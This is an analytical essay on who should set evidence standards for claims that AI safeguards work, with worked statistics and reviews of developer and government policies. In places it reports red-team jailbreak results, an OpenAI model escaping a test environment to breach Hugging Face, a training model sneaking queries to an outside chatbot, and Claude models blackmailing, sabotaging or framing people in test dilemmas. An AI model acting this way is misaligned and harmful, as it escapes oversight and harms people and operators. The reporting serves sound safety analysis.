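# Who should set evidentiary thresholds for claims that an AI mitigation works

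## What an evidentiary threshold is and what setting one involves

An AI mitigation, which many people in the field call a "safeguard", is a measure meant to lower a risk from an AI system. Examples include safety training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, filters that block such requests, monitoring of what users do, and limits on who gets access. Some models could do serious harm without their mitigations, and before a developer releases one of these models, someone has to conclude that the mitigations work. The evidentiary threshold is the amount and kind of evidence that whoever decides this requires before accepting the claim.

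Developers, governments, public testing institutes, standards bodies, licensed assessors and the research community each have a case for setting evidentiary thresholds. People disagree about which of them should do it, partly on substance and partly because they use "threshold" for at least three different things and "setting" for several separate acts.

Suppose a company has a chat model that, without safeguards, could help a beginner make a biological weapon. The company adds a filter, which is a smaller model that reads each request and draft answer and blocks the dangerous ones. The company then announces that the filter works.

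### What the claim has to contain

Nobody can test that announcement because it leaves out whom the filter works against, how well, and for how long. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* addresses these omissions. The institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, asks developers first to turn a usage policy, such as a ban on cyberattacks, into a requirement that safeguards prevent them. Developers also state which attackers they have in mind and what assumptions they make. They then list their safeguards, document evidence that they work, partly with help from third parties, and plan regular reassessment. Finally, they decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

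*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows what a complete claim might look like. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The main claim in this one is that, given its safeguards, the AI assistant does not pose a risk of large-scale harm above some level T, in expectation. The attackers are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The main claim depends on smaller ones, any of which could be false even if the filter scores well. The test requests must resemble what real attackers would ask. The red team (people with an incentive to break the safeguards) must be more competent on average than the novices and at least as well equipped. The safeguards in the test must be no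 stronger than those in the released product, and the model must behave in the test as it will in use.

A case from late 2026 suggests why the condition about matching safeguards matters. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the outside evaluator SecureBio tested several configurations of an OpenAI model on requests for help in evading the screening of DNA synthesis orders. Every configuration with the full production safeguards refused every request. With the biological classifiers switched off, an early version refused only 2.1% of them, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused them all. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers. Before that update, claims of 100% and 2% refusal were both true, depending on whether they described the full safeguards or the model without its classifiers. The difference matters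 because attackers can sometimes get around classifiers, and because a developer may turn them off for trusted customers.

Whether a claim holds also depends on what the attacker has. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, studied a different filter, which removes viral proteins from a protein model's training data. The filtered models got worse at predictions about viral proteins and stayed about as good at other predictions, and the effect grew with model size. But further training on the missing protein families restored the lost ability, for about $80 of computing time on the largest model. The filter therefore works against someone who uses the model as released, but not against someone who has the model's weights and the relevant sequences and can pay for the extra training.

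A testable claim about the biological-weapons filter would be roughly that, as long as this version of the filter is switched on and the company maintains it, access to the model will not enable novices with less than $30,000 to add more than T to the expected harm from biological attacks.

### Capability, risk and evidentiary thresholds

The T in that claim is a risk threshold, the level of risk above which an activity is unacceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines it by likelihood and severity of harm and contrasts it with a capability threshold, a level of model ability at which stronger mitigations become necessary. In the example, the capability threshold might be the point at which the model's instructions would let a novice obtain a dangerous pathogen, and the company built the filter because the model had crossed it. The risk threshold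 applies to the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the filter in place. The paper gives the example of a company that accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon.

Older industries have numbers of this kind. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant-year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Koessler and colleagues think estimates of AI risk are still too poor for companies to rely mainly on such figures. They advise companies to use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, and then to rely mainly on the latter, because companies can measure capabilities better than risk.

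Both kinds of threshold can appear in a company's acceptance criteria, the written conditions under which it treats the remaining risk as acceptable. Neither specifies how much proof the company must provide. A company could state exactly which ability triggers the filter and how much residual risk it will tolerate, without saying whether 300 test prompts are enough or three million are needed, or whether its own staff may write them. Published frameworks leave such questions open. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a graded review of developers' safety policies, praises one developer for listing ways to assess its safeguards but marks it down because the list covers only "potential" assessments. The review calls for the developer to describe what evidence would be sufficient to show that its safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's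 intentions) met the required level.

### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose the company's testers send the filter 300 dangerous requests and it blocks all of them. Surgeons face the same statistical problem when they report a series of operations without a death. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) is a short reminder to them that a complication that has not happened yet can still happen, and it gives a simple formula that bounds how often.

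The derivation takes a few lines. Let p be the chance that any one request gets through, and assume that the trials are independent and that p is the same in each. The chance that the filter blocks all n requests is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it is a good approximation once n is above 30. With n = 300 the limit is 3/300, or 1%.

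A popular model gets so many requests that even a 1% failure rate matters. At that rate, 10,000 of every million dangerous attempts would succeed. The true number might be zero, but the test cannot rule out 10,000. To lower the limit to one in a million, the company would need three million trials without a failure, and to match the aviation figure, an airline would need about three billion flight-hours without a catastrophic failure. Nobody reaches such numbers by counting trials alone, so very strict thresholds have to rest partly on argument about how the system works.

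Whoever picks the confidence level, here 95%, sets part of the evidentiary threshold. At 99% confidence the numerator rises from 3 to about 4.6, so the same 300 clean trials support a limit of 1.5% rather than 1%.

A leaky filter can also produce a clean run by chance. One that lets through one request in 200 would block all 300 requests in a test about 22% of the time. Someone with no special skill who made 1,000 independent attempts against that filter would have a better than 99% chance of at least one success.

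### Attackers who adapt

The 3/n limit does not hold against real attackers because, unlike surgical patients, they adapt. They look at what a model's filter blocked, reword their request, and try again. When a wording works, they reuse it and share it with others. The trials are therefore not independent, and p is no longer a fixed property of the filter because it depends on who is asking and what they have learned.

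The extreme case is a universal jailbreak, a trick that converts almost any forbidden request into one the system will answer. Against an attacker who has one, the failure rate is close to 100%, whatever the results on the 300 test prompts. The AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. It also found that the expert time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Anyone who asked only whether testers broke the system would have missed that change, because they broke both models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that attackers still succeed at a high rate and that not all safeguards have proved themselves equally well in real use.

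An adaptive attack is a test in which the attacker knows the mitigation and adjusts to it. Clymer and colleagues use such tests to measure effort instead of a failure rate. Each member of the red team tries to get answers to a representative set of dangerous requests. The developer plots the number of answers obtained against the hours spent, adding time lost to account bans. The developer then estimates how long novices are willing to keep trying and how much the assistant would help them if they got through. Finally, the developer subtracts the risk in a world without the assistant from the resulting risk and compares the difference with T.

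This is a better quantity to measure because it stays meaningful as attackers learn. It is also less certain, because the estimates of willingness and of help come largely from surveys of experts, and the calculation fails if real attackers are better than the red team. Clymer and colleagues expect safeguards to weaken after release as the pool of adversaries grows, so in their scheme the red team keeps testing indefinitely, and the developer has to correct any problem before the estimated risk passes T. They allow one month for the correction and acknowledge that this period is arbitrary.

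### How sure is sure enough

No test makes the company certain, so it needs a rule for acting without certainty. Suppose that releasing the model brings a benefit B if the filter works and a loss L if it fails, both measured against not releasing. Let q be the probability that the filter works. The expected value of release is

q × B − (1 − q) × L

and this is above zero only when q is greater than L/(L + B). If the loss would be nine times the benefit (L = 9B), the company should release only if it is more than 90% sure. If the loss would be 99 times the benefit (L = 99B), it should be more than 99% sure.

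Two bodies can therefore agree about the evidence and still disagree about the release. If both put q at 0.95, but one puts L at 9B and the other at 99B, the first expects a gain of 0.5B from release and the second expects a loss of 4B. More testing might change q, but it will not show how bad a biological attack is compared with the good the model does. This is why the question of who sets the threshold involves older philosophical arguments about value judgements in science.

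Medicine uses the same rule. A doctor who is unsure whether a patient has a disease should treat if the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the harm of treating a healthy one. *How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which the benefit is nine times the harm, so the threshold is a 10% chance of disease. The formula is equivalent to H/(H + B), and the biological filter differs only in that it inverts the ratio. *The threshold model revisited* contains the classic derivation by Pauker and Kassirer, who set the expected value of treating equal to that of not treating to find the point of indifference.

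Djulbegovic and colleagues also gave written cases to 41 participants, nearly all of them practising physicians. Fewer chose to treat when the threshold was higher, as the rule implies. But a model that combines calculation with intuition and anticipated regret predicted their choices better than the rule did, even though the instructions for the base case gave them the calculated threshold. This small study of doctors is limited evidence, but it gives some reason to care who applies a threshold as well as who sets it.

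The rule has limits. It treats the filter as either working or failing, so somebody first has to define "works", for instance as keeping residual risk below T. The probability q is then a judgement about that whole claim, and 300 clean trials with a 1% limit on the failure rate do not make q equal to 0.99. If the loss is so large that no benefit compares with it, L/(L + B) is so close to 1 that no realistic evidence would meet the threshold. B can also change over time. SecureBio runs a benchmark called BioTIER, with 542 biology prompts that include dangerous questions a model should refuse and harmless or borderline ones it should answer. For *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), SecureBio reran the benchmark on models already in use. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless and borderline questions on October 29, 2026 and 56.7% a week later, while still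 refusing nearly all the dangerous ones. A filter that blocks fewer legitimate biologists has a larger B, so justifying release takes slightly less certainty.

### When a good score carries little information

The probability q comes mostly from tests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at Anthropic that shows how a test can stop providing evidence about q. The experiment concerned safety training, a different mitigation from the filter. Its test put Claude models into fictional dilemmas in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases.

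The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples very similar to the test, all showing an AI declining to misbehave, but the misbehaviour rate fell only to 15%. When they rewrote the training answers so that the AI reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and nearly three times as much of this data brought it to about 1%. Separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of misbehaviour and which the training data did not imitate, did not show a matching improvement. Kutasov and colleagues call training on data this similar to the test risky because it reduces their ability to detect misalignment without reducing misalignment much in general.

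Kutasov and colleagues got the same improvement on the test with a far smaller set of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. That model also did better on the audit. Two versions of one model could therefore get nearly the same score but differ in how safely they behaved elsewhere, and an outsider could not tell from the score alone which was safer. The result comes from one company's mid-sized and small models, and the researchers warn that even a 0% rate on their tests guarantees nothing about situations the tests do not cover.

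An example with invented numbers shows how this affects the release decision. Suppose the company starts out thinking its mitigation is as likely to work as not. A working mitigation always passes the test, and a broken one passes one time in 20. A pass then raises q from 0.50 to about 0.95, above the 0.90 bar. Now suppose the company has trained on cases like the test, so that a broken mitigation passes eight times in ten. The same pass raises q only to about 0.56, well below the bar. The score is the same in both cases, so a threshold written purely as a score ("at most 1% failures") can be met without the evidence the score was supposed to represent. A sound threshold would also have to cover how the developer prepared for the test, or require that the test be kept out of the developer's hands.

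### Four decisions inside one phrase

"Setting the threshold" for the filter turns out to involve at least four decisions, and different bodies could hold them:

1. How much risk to tolerate, which fixes T and the weighing of L against B.
2. What evidence counts: which attacks, how many trials, what confidence level, how much time for the red team.
3. Who runs the tests.
4. Who rules that the results meet the threshold.

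*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows international risk management standards in separating planning, when an organisation sets its criteria, from risk analysis and from the later evaluation, when it compares the results with those criteria. The paper also finds that emerging safety practices for advanced AI often fit these established frameworks badly.

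Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as ultimately the most legitimate body to set risk tolerance, since the choice depends on matters such as the value of a life and how cautious to be under deep uncertainty. Participants at a workshop that the AI Security Institute held with the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, took a similar view of what the choice involves. The OECD's summary, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, reduces thresholds to the question of how safe is safe enough, and the participants wanted the public and civil society involved in answering it. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, by contrast, developers choose the level of risk they find acceptable but must define their criteria in advance, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

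One party can test a mitigation while another decides whether the evidence is sufficient. SecureBio chose its own methods for testing GPT-6.2 Astra and reported its findings, but OpenAI changed the model and released it. In the AI Security Institute's scheme, the developer decides whether the evidence is sufficient, though the institute sees value in showing the reasoning to outsiders for critique.

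If one body sets the risk tolerance and another sets the evidence rules, the second can undo the first's choice. A parliament could set T at one in a million, but that strict limit would have very little effect if the company then decided that 300 prompts count as proof. This may happen without anyone intending it, in a technical annex that few people read.

### Credibility and updatability

One standard for comparing the candidates is credibility. A threshold is credible when outsiders have reason to trust it because its setter is competent, informed and not rewarded for a particular answer. One setter rarely has all three qualities. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have the intelligence about malicious actors and society's weak points. They also see a trade-off in fixing a risk threshold beforehand.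 Doing so stops a company from deciding after the fact that whatever risk it found was acceptable, but it also gives the company a stronger motive to produce a low estimate, and AI risk estimates are uncertain enough to make that easy.

A threshold is updatable if its setter can change it promptly when the evidence changes, giving reasons and not quietly weakening it. Thresholds need to be updatable because mitigations change quickly. Developers' safety documents describe safeguards at or just before launch, and SecureBio has found large shifts afterwards in how often models refuse dangerous biology questions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro went from refusing 46% of them to 74%, and Grok 4.7 fell from 88.5% to about 80% in roughly a month. A ruling that either model's filter met some standard would have been out of date within weeks or months, and a new style of attack can make the standard itself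 out of date just as quickly.

The two standards conflict in places. The European requirement to define criteria in advance adds credibility because, as CSET notes, developers cannot then adjust their tolerance shortly before a release. But if a new jailbreak appears just before the release, somebody needs the authority to raise the threshold immediately, and a rule that only stops developers from lowering it does not provide that authority.

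## The case for developers setting their own thresholds

Developers have the authority to tighten a threshold immediately, and they are usually the first to learn that they should. In 2026 OpenAI let some of its staff use a model designed to work on one task for a long time, and the model misbehaved in ways that the company's pre-release tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring that follows a whole run of actions, and then restored limited access, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). A regulator could not have done this because none had the model.

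Developers also hold the records of what people try to do with their models, and they employ the people who built the safeguards. In an October 2024 entry in the public log of changes to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) described a plan to retrain its filters regularly on attacks found through monitoring, bug bounties and red-teaming. Because such filters keep changing, an outsider's detailed test of one could be out of date within a month.

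Developers can rewrite their criteria about as fast. Anthropic put a new version of its policy into force on February 24, 2026, and revised it on April 2, April 29, May 26 and July 8, with no gap longer than 43 days. OpenAI moved at a similar speed after one of its unreleased models escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The security response began on July 5. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by August 7 OpenAI had new monitoring on every use of its next model, Astra, that involved tools. The monitoring samples every token (the small units of text that a model produces), is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and uses about 20% more computing power.

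The same episode counts against the developers, though. OpenAI had no monitoring running on the model that escaped, and its chief scientist explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had better information about that model than anyone else, and it still misjudged which safeguards the model needed.

Another argument is that nobody yet knows enough to write good rules in advance. Anthropic says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it cannot specify in detail beforehand which tests will settle whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, or which mitigations will then be enough. It therefore asks for a strong argument that a model is safe and leaves the form of the argument open. Anthropic admits that two parties may disagree badly about what a good argument looks like. If the science is this unsettled, the people closest to the experiments have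 a decent claim to decide what evidence counts, but a much weaker claim to decide how much risk everyone else should bear.

### Who decides at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since July 8, 2026. Its own experts assess the risks and draft the report. Other staff look for gaps and weak methods, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release goes ahead. After approving the report, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board.

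The procedure is stricter when Anthropic relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose the same danger. The board and the trust must then explicitly approve the report.

Anthropic has to commission a full outside review only if a report covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out too much for a reader to judge the conclusions. People within Anthropic's governance structure decide whether these conditions are met, although the trust can also request a review at any time. The reviewers may have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see a nearly complete report, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They can publicly disagree with the company but cannot stop a release.

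OpenAI's main document is its *Preparedness Framework*, whose current version dates from April 2025. A group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees these decisions. The company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, because most of it dates from 2023 and no longer fits the systems OpenAI is building.

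OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company will not deploy a model whose residual risk is above "acceptable levels" unless it adds mitigations that lower the risk enough. Staff must record why the remaining risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. Recording those conditions is a good requirement because later readers can see what would have changed the decision. But OpenAI gives no figure for the acceptable level, and it describes deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold as a "holistic judgment" based on all the available evidence.

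When OpenAI's tests cannot rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold, the company has treated the model as having crossed it. OpenAI is less definite about doubts over safeguards, for which it promises "appropriate safety margins" without specifying their size.

When a Google DeepMind model reaches one of the capability thresholds in the company's *Frontier Safety Framework*, staff develop safeguards and write a safety case arguing that these reduce the risk to an acceptable level. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, general release can follow only after a governance body within the company has approved the safety case.

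| | Who prepares the evidence | Who reviews it | Who accepts the residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In-house experts | Other staff, usually some outsiders, and formal outside reviewers in a few cases | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and trust if marginal risk is central |
| OpenAI | Company staff, with some outside testing | Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership, with a board committee overseeing it |
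| Google DeepMind | Company staff | Corporate governance body | The same body |

In all three companies, the final decision rests with people who work for the company or have a role in its governance. None of the three commits itself to a number, such as a maximum attack success rate (the share of attempts to defeat a mitigation that succeed). Their competitors xAI and Magic come closer. METR, a research group that tests AI models, found in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that both relied heavily on benchmark scores, unlike most other developers. A numerical rule is easier for outsiders to check, but it does not guarantee that a developer is careful. xAI received a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, while Anthropic, which relies on argument, came first overall.

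### OpenAI's safety cases

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally the documentation would amount to a written safety argument, or safety case. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and doubts that safety cases can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and unexpected behaviour appears at each level of capability. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents.

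This moves the decision earlier. Most developer frameworks developed around the question of whether to release a model, but OpenAI had no plans to release the model that broke into Hugging Face. A threshold that applies only at launch would not have covered that model.

In November 2026 OpenAI followed up with *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, use by staff, and release. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, adds that OpenAI will stop training or hold back a release if the evidence falls short of its standard. During research OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think it can yet trust a model's training alone to prevent harm. Staff then use the model outside the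 isolated environment, where it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code, so the argument that it is safe has to depend more on the model's behaviour and on filters.

An incident on September 20, 2026 shows what evidence for one of these safeguards can look like. A model in training found a flaw in the network settings and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring caught this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and staff stopped the job after two and a half hours. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent blocks. It also has a central control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A safety case for that control would also have to count the time people take to decide to give the order, which was the larger part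 of the delay in September.

### One decision from start to finish

In May 2025 Anthropic decided that a set of safeguards was good enough for a new model, Claude Opus 4. The company's policy at the time sorted protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, and called for the third level once a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled out this capability in every earlier model. It concluded that it could no longer do so for Claude Opus 4, though it had not established that the model had the capability, and it released the model with ASL-3 protections on May 22.

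Anthropic's policy asked for red-teaming to show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to consistently extract information that would greatly increase their ability to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic had to decide what "realistic", "consistently" and "greatly" meant, and those decisions set the evidentiary threshold.

Anthropic's published design had four layers: limits on who gets which kind of access, filters that screen requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring afterwards, and a procedure for fixing the system when someone finds a jailbreak. Most of the public evidence concerned the filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic trained them on artificial examples that a language model generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

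For the first test, Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000. To win, they needed one universal jailbreak that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over about two months, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused far too many harmless requests for Anthropic to use it in a product.

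The company then built a more practical version and tested it on 10,000 artificial attack prompts. The filters cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. They also increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%.

The two best-known results come from different systems. People spent 3,000 hours testing a filter that was stricter than anything Anthropic could release, while the low rate of false refusals comes from a version that had so far faced mainly artificial attacks. The first result therefore fails Clymer and colleagues' condition that the tested safeguards be no stronger than those in the product.

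Anthropic later tested the practical version in a public challenge in February 2025, in which 339 participants held more than 300,000 conversations with a protected model over about a week. Four participants got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. In the week before the May decision, Anthropic also ran a new bounty on updated filters, offering up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak. These tests used earlier models than Claude Opus 4.

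Even the 4.4% is hard to interpret as a measure of safety. At that rate, an attacker making 16 independent tries would have a better-than-even chance of at least one success, though the company may ban the attacker before the sixteenth. A single answer is also far from enough to build a working weapon. Anthropic therefore had to argue that, although some attackers could get through, few would have the skill and time to do so consistently, and that monitoring and repair would limit what those few could do. This argument is reasonable, and better than a refusal rate alone. But the policy fixed no number of hours and no maximum success rate beforehand, so nobody outside could have predicted which results would lead Anthropic to refuse.

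Anthropic also changed part of the standard shortly before meeting it. The security half of ASL-3 covers theft of the model. The policy originally excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control from the list of thieves it had to stop. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Eight days later it announced that it had put the standard into effect. Anthropic logged the change publicly and called it minor. Perhaps it was, since protecting a model from the company's own engineers is extremely hard and the old wording was narrow. But the timing would be difficult to defend in any industry where companies did not write the standards they had to meet.

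The policy's requirements for these safeguards have changed since then. In version 3.4, Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections, including filters "at least as robust as" the original ones, access controls for trusted users, red-teaming and bug bounties. It must publish updates in its Risk Reports. The standard now compares new filters with the company's earlier ones, so engineers can test both against the same attacks. But a filter could meet this standard by staying as robust as it was in 2025, even if the model behind it became much more dangerous and attackers much better.

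Anthropic recommends that all AI developers make a strong case that their models will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, and that nobody can reliably and sustainably get around the safeguards. The company expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting. For models that could replace the rare experts who design new weapons, it recommends safeguards that even well-funded teams would be unlikely to break reliably. For its own models in this category, it promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to a wider set of uses.

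### What outside graders found

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' policies in December 2025. It used 65 criteria, drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, which covered finding risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. The companies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

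Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. This matters for who should set evidentiary thresholds, because a company that has never stated how much risk it accepts cannot show that its evidence is sufficient. A developer could reply that the criteria come from industries with decades of accident data, and that a made-up probability would be worse than an honest paragraph of reasoning. Koessler and colleagues lend this some support by advising against relying mainly on numerical risk estimates for now. This reply accounts for the missing numbers, but not for how little companies say in words about what they would refuse to accept.

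The grades measure only what developers had written down by late 2025. A company may be more or less careful than its grade suggests, for example if it scored low because its policy was vague. The reviewers also found that some revisions had weakened earlier commitments. That is a more serious problem for the developers' case, because quick revision is supposed to be a major advantage of letting them set their own thresholds.

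GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that, in the first version of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that as a general commitment. Anthropic argues in the current text that if one developer stops while others carry on with weaker protections, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its influence. It still commits to delay if it is clearly ahead with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

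The change angered some people who had relied on the old promise. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary by thezvi, argues that it broke commitments many had used in making important decisions, and describes flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the drafting defended the new policy, saying that some of the old requirements had been distorting the company's safety work. The same post concedes that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself irrevocably, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

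Anthropic announced this weakening, gave reasons for it and published the new text, as an updatable threshold requires. It also removed the part of the policy that would have burdened the company most, at about the time that burden was becoming likely. The competitive pressure Anthropic cites is real, but if competition can override a developer's threshold, then the threshold depends partly on the least cautious competitor.

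### California's law and "trust but verify"

California has made this kind of self-regulation a legal duty. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train a model using more than a set amount of computing. They must write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they identify dangerous capabilities, apply mitigations, use outside assessors, and review whether the mitigations are adequate before deploying a model. The law lets each developer decide what its thresholds are.

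The developer must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or about its compliance with the framework. It must report serious safety incidents to the state, and the law protects certain employees who report dangers. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to be covered.

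Supporters call this approach "trust but verify", a phrase Anthropic used when it endorsed the bill in September 2025. They argue that officials do not yet know which tests predict real harm, so they would probably write bad ones into law, and companies would spend their effort passing them. If developers write the rules instead, outsiders can compare competing methods. The legal duty to follow its published policy stops a company from privately abandoning it during a rush to launch. The state also collects incident reports, which it will need if it later wants stricter rules.

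This is a good argument for SB 53 over no law at all, but a weaker one for letting developers continue to set evidentiary thresholds, because the state can verify only that a company did what it wrote. OpenAI, for example, says it will not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, but the published text does not define an acceptable level. An attorney general would have to find out what that level was before proving a violation. Breaking a promise that "no more than 1% of attacks will succeed" would be much easier to prove, so the law gives cautious companies a reason to keep their commitments vague.

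The voluntary policies that researchers read and grade are not necessarily the texts that California can enforce, so a company could weaken one without changing the other. OpenAI names its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under the California law and uses it for the EU's code of practice too. Its separate *Preparedness Framework* covers its own approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic likewise handles laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents.

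### Grading one's own work

The obvious objection is that developers would be judging their own evidence. A company that rejects its own evidence loses revenue and may fall behind competitors, so it has a motive to find the evidence sufficient, and this motive can affect its judgment even if nobody lies. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out one of its thresholds, for models that automate AI research, was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company responded sensibly by committing to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, but its own staff still made the subjective assessments.

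Small lapses can show how developers treat their own rules under pressure. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. One of its remedies was to extend the interval to six months, on the grounds that rushing makes tests worse. The review also found that other evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The three-day delay probably hurt nobody, and these lapses are public only because Anthropic reported them.

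Reorganisation can also weaken a threshold that relies on expert judgement, because that judgement depends on which experts the company keeps. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Outsiders have few ways to check which account is correct.

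OpenAI has made decisions that constrained its own work, which is evidence against the objection that developers grade themselves generously. In August 2026 it paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest training run on hold. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, a rating that obliged OpenAI to add stronger safeguards. A company that always graded itself generously would have rated Astra lower. However, these decisions came after a public and embarrassing breach, so they are better evidence that developers respond to failures than that they would refuse a release without one.

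OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to allow outside review. OpenAI named four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, to examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from within the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the rules on conflicts of interest and publication that apply to this work. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside check of whether it followed its own procedures, but not of whether the results were good enough.

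Anthropic does not defend self-grading as a permanent arrangement. Its policy says its recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all the relevant developers, deciding who must argue for safety and which arguments are adequate. If this happens through national regulation, Anthropic wants countries to harmonise their standards of evidence so that developers have no reason to look for the most lenient country.

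## The case for governments and the EU Code of Practice

The main case for letting governments set the threshold is that it gives some say to people who could be harmed but have no say in what the company decides. If a model's filter failed and a pandemic followed, most of the people who died would never have used the model or agreed to the company's terms of service. They can, however, vote ministers out, challenge officials in court and read what both told parliament. This argument applies most directly to deciding how much risk to tolerate.

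Economic incentives can also lead a company to set the threshold too low. A company that releases a model collects much of the benefit if the filter works, but can lose no more than it owns if the filter fails. Suppose that a failure would do damage worth 99 times the benefit (99B), and that the company would be bankrupt after losing 9B. By the L/(L + B) rule, the company needs to be 90% sure that the filter works, while the public needs to be 99% sure. At 95%, an honest executive working only for the shareholders would release the model, expecting to gain 0.5B and leaving everyone else with an expected loss of 4.5B. Incentives can also make a company too cautious, because a model that speeds up medical research may be worth far more to patients than the developer can charge. A government at least has a reason to count the losses and benefits to everyone outside the company.

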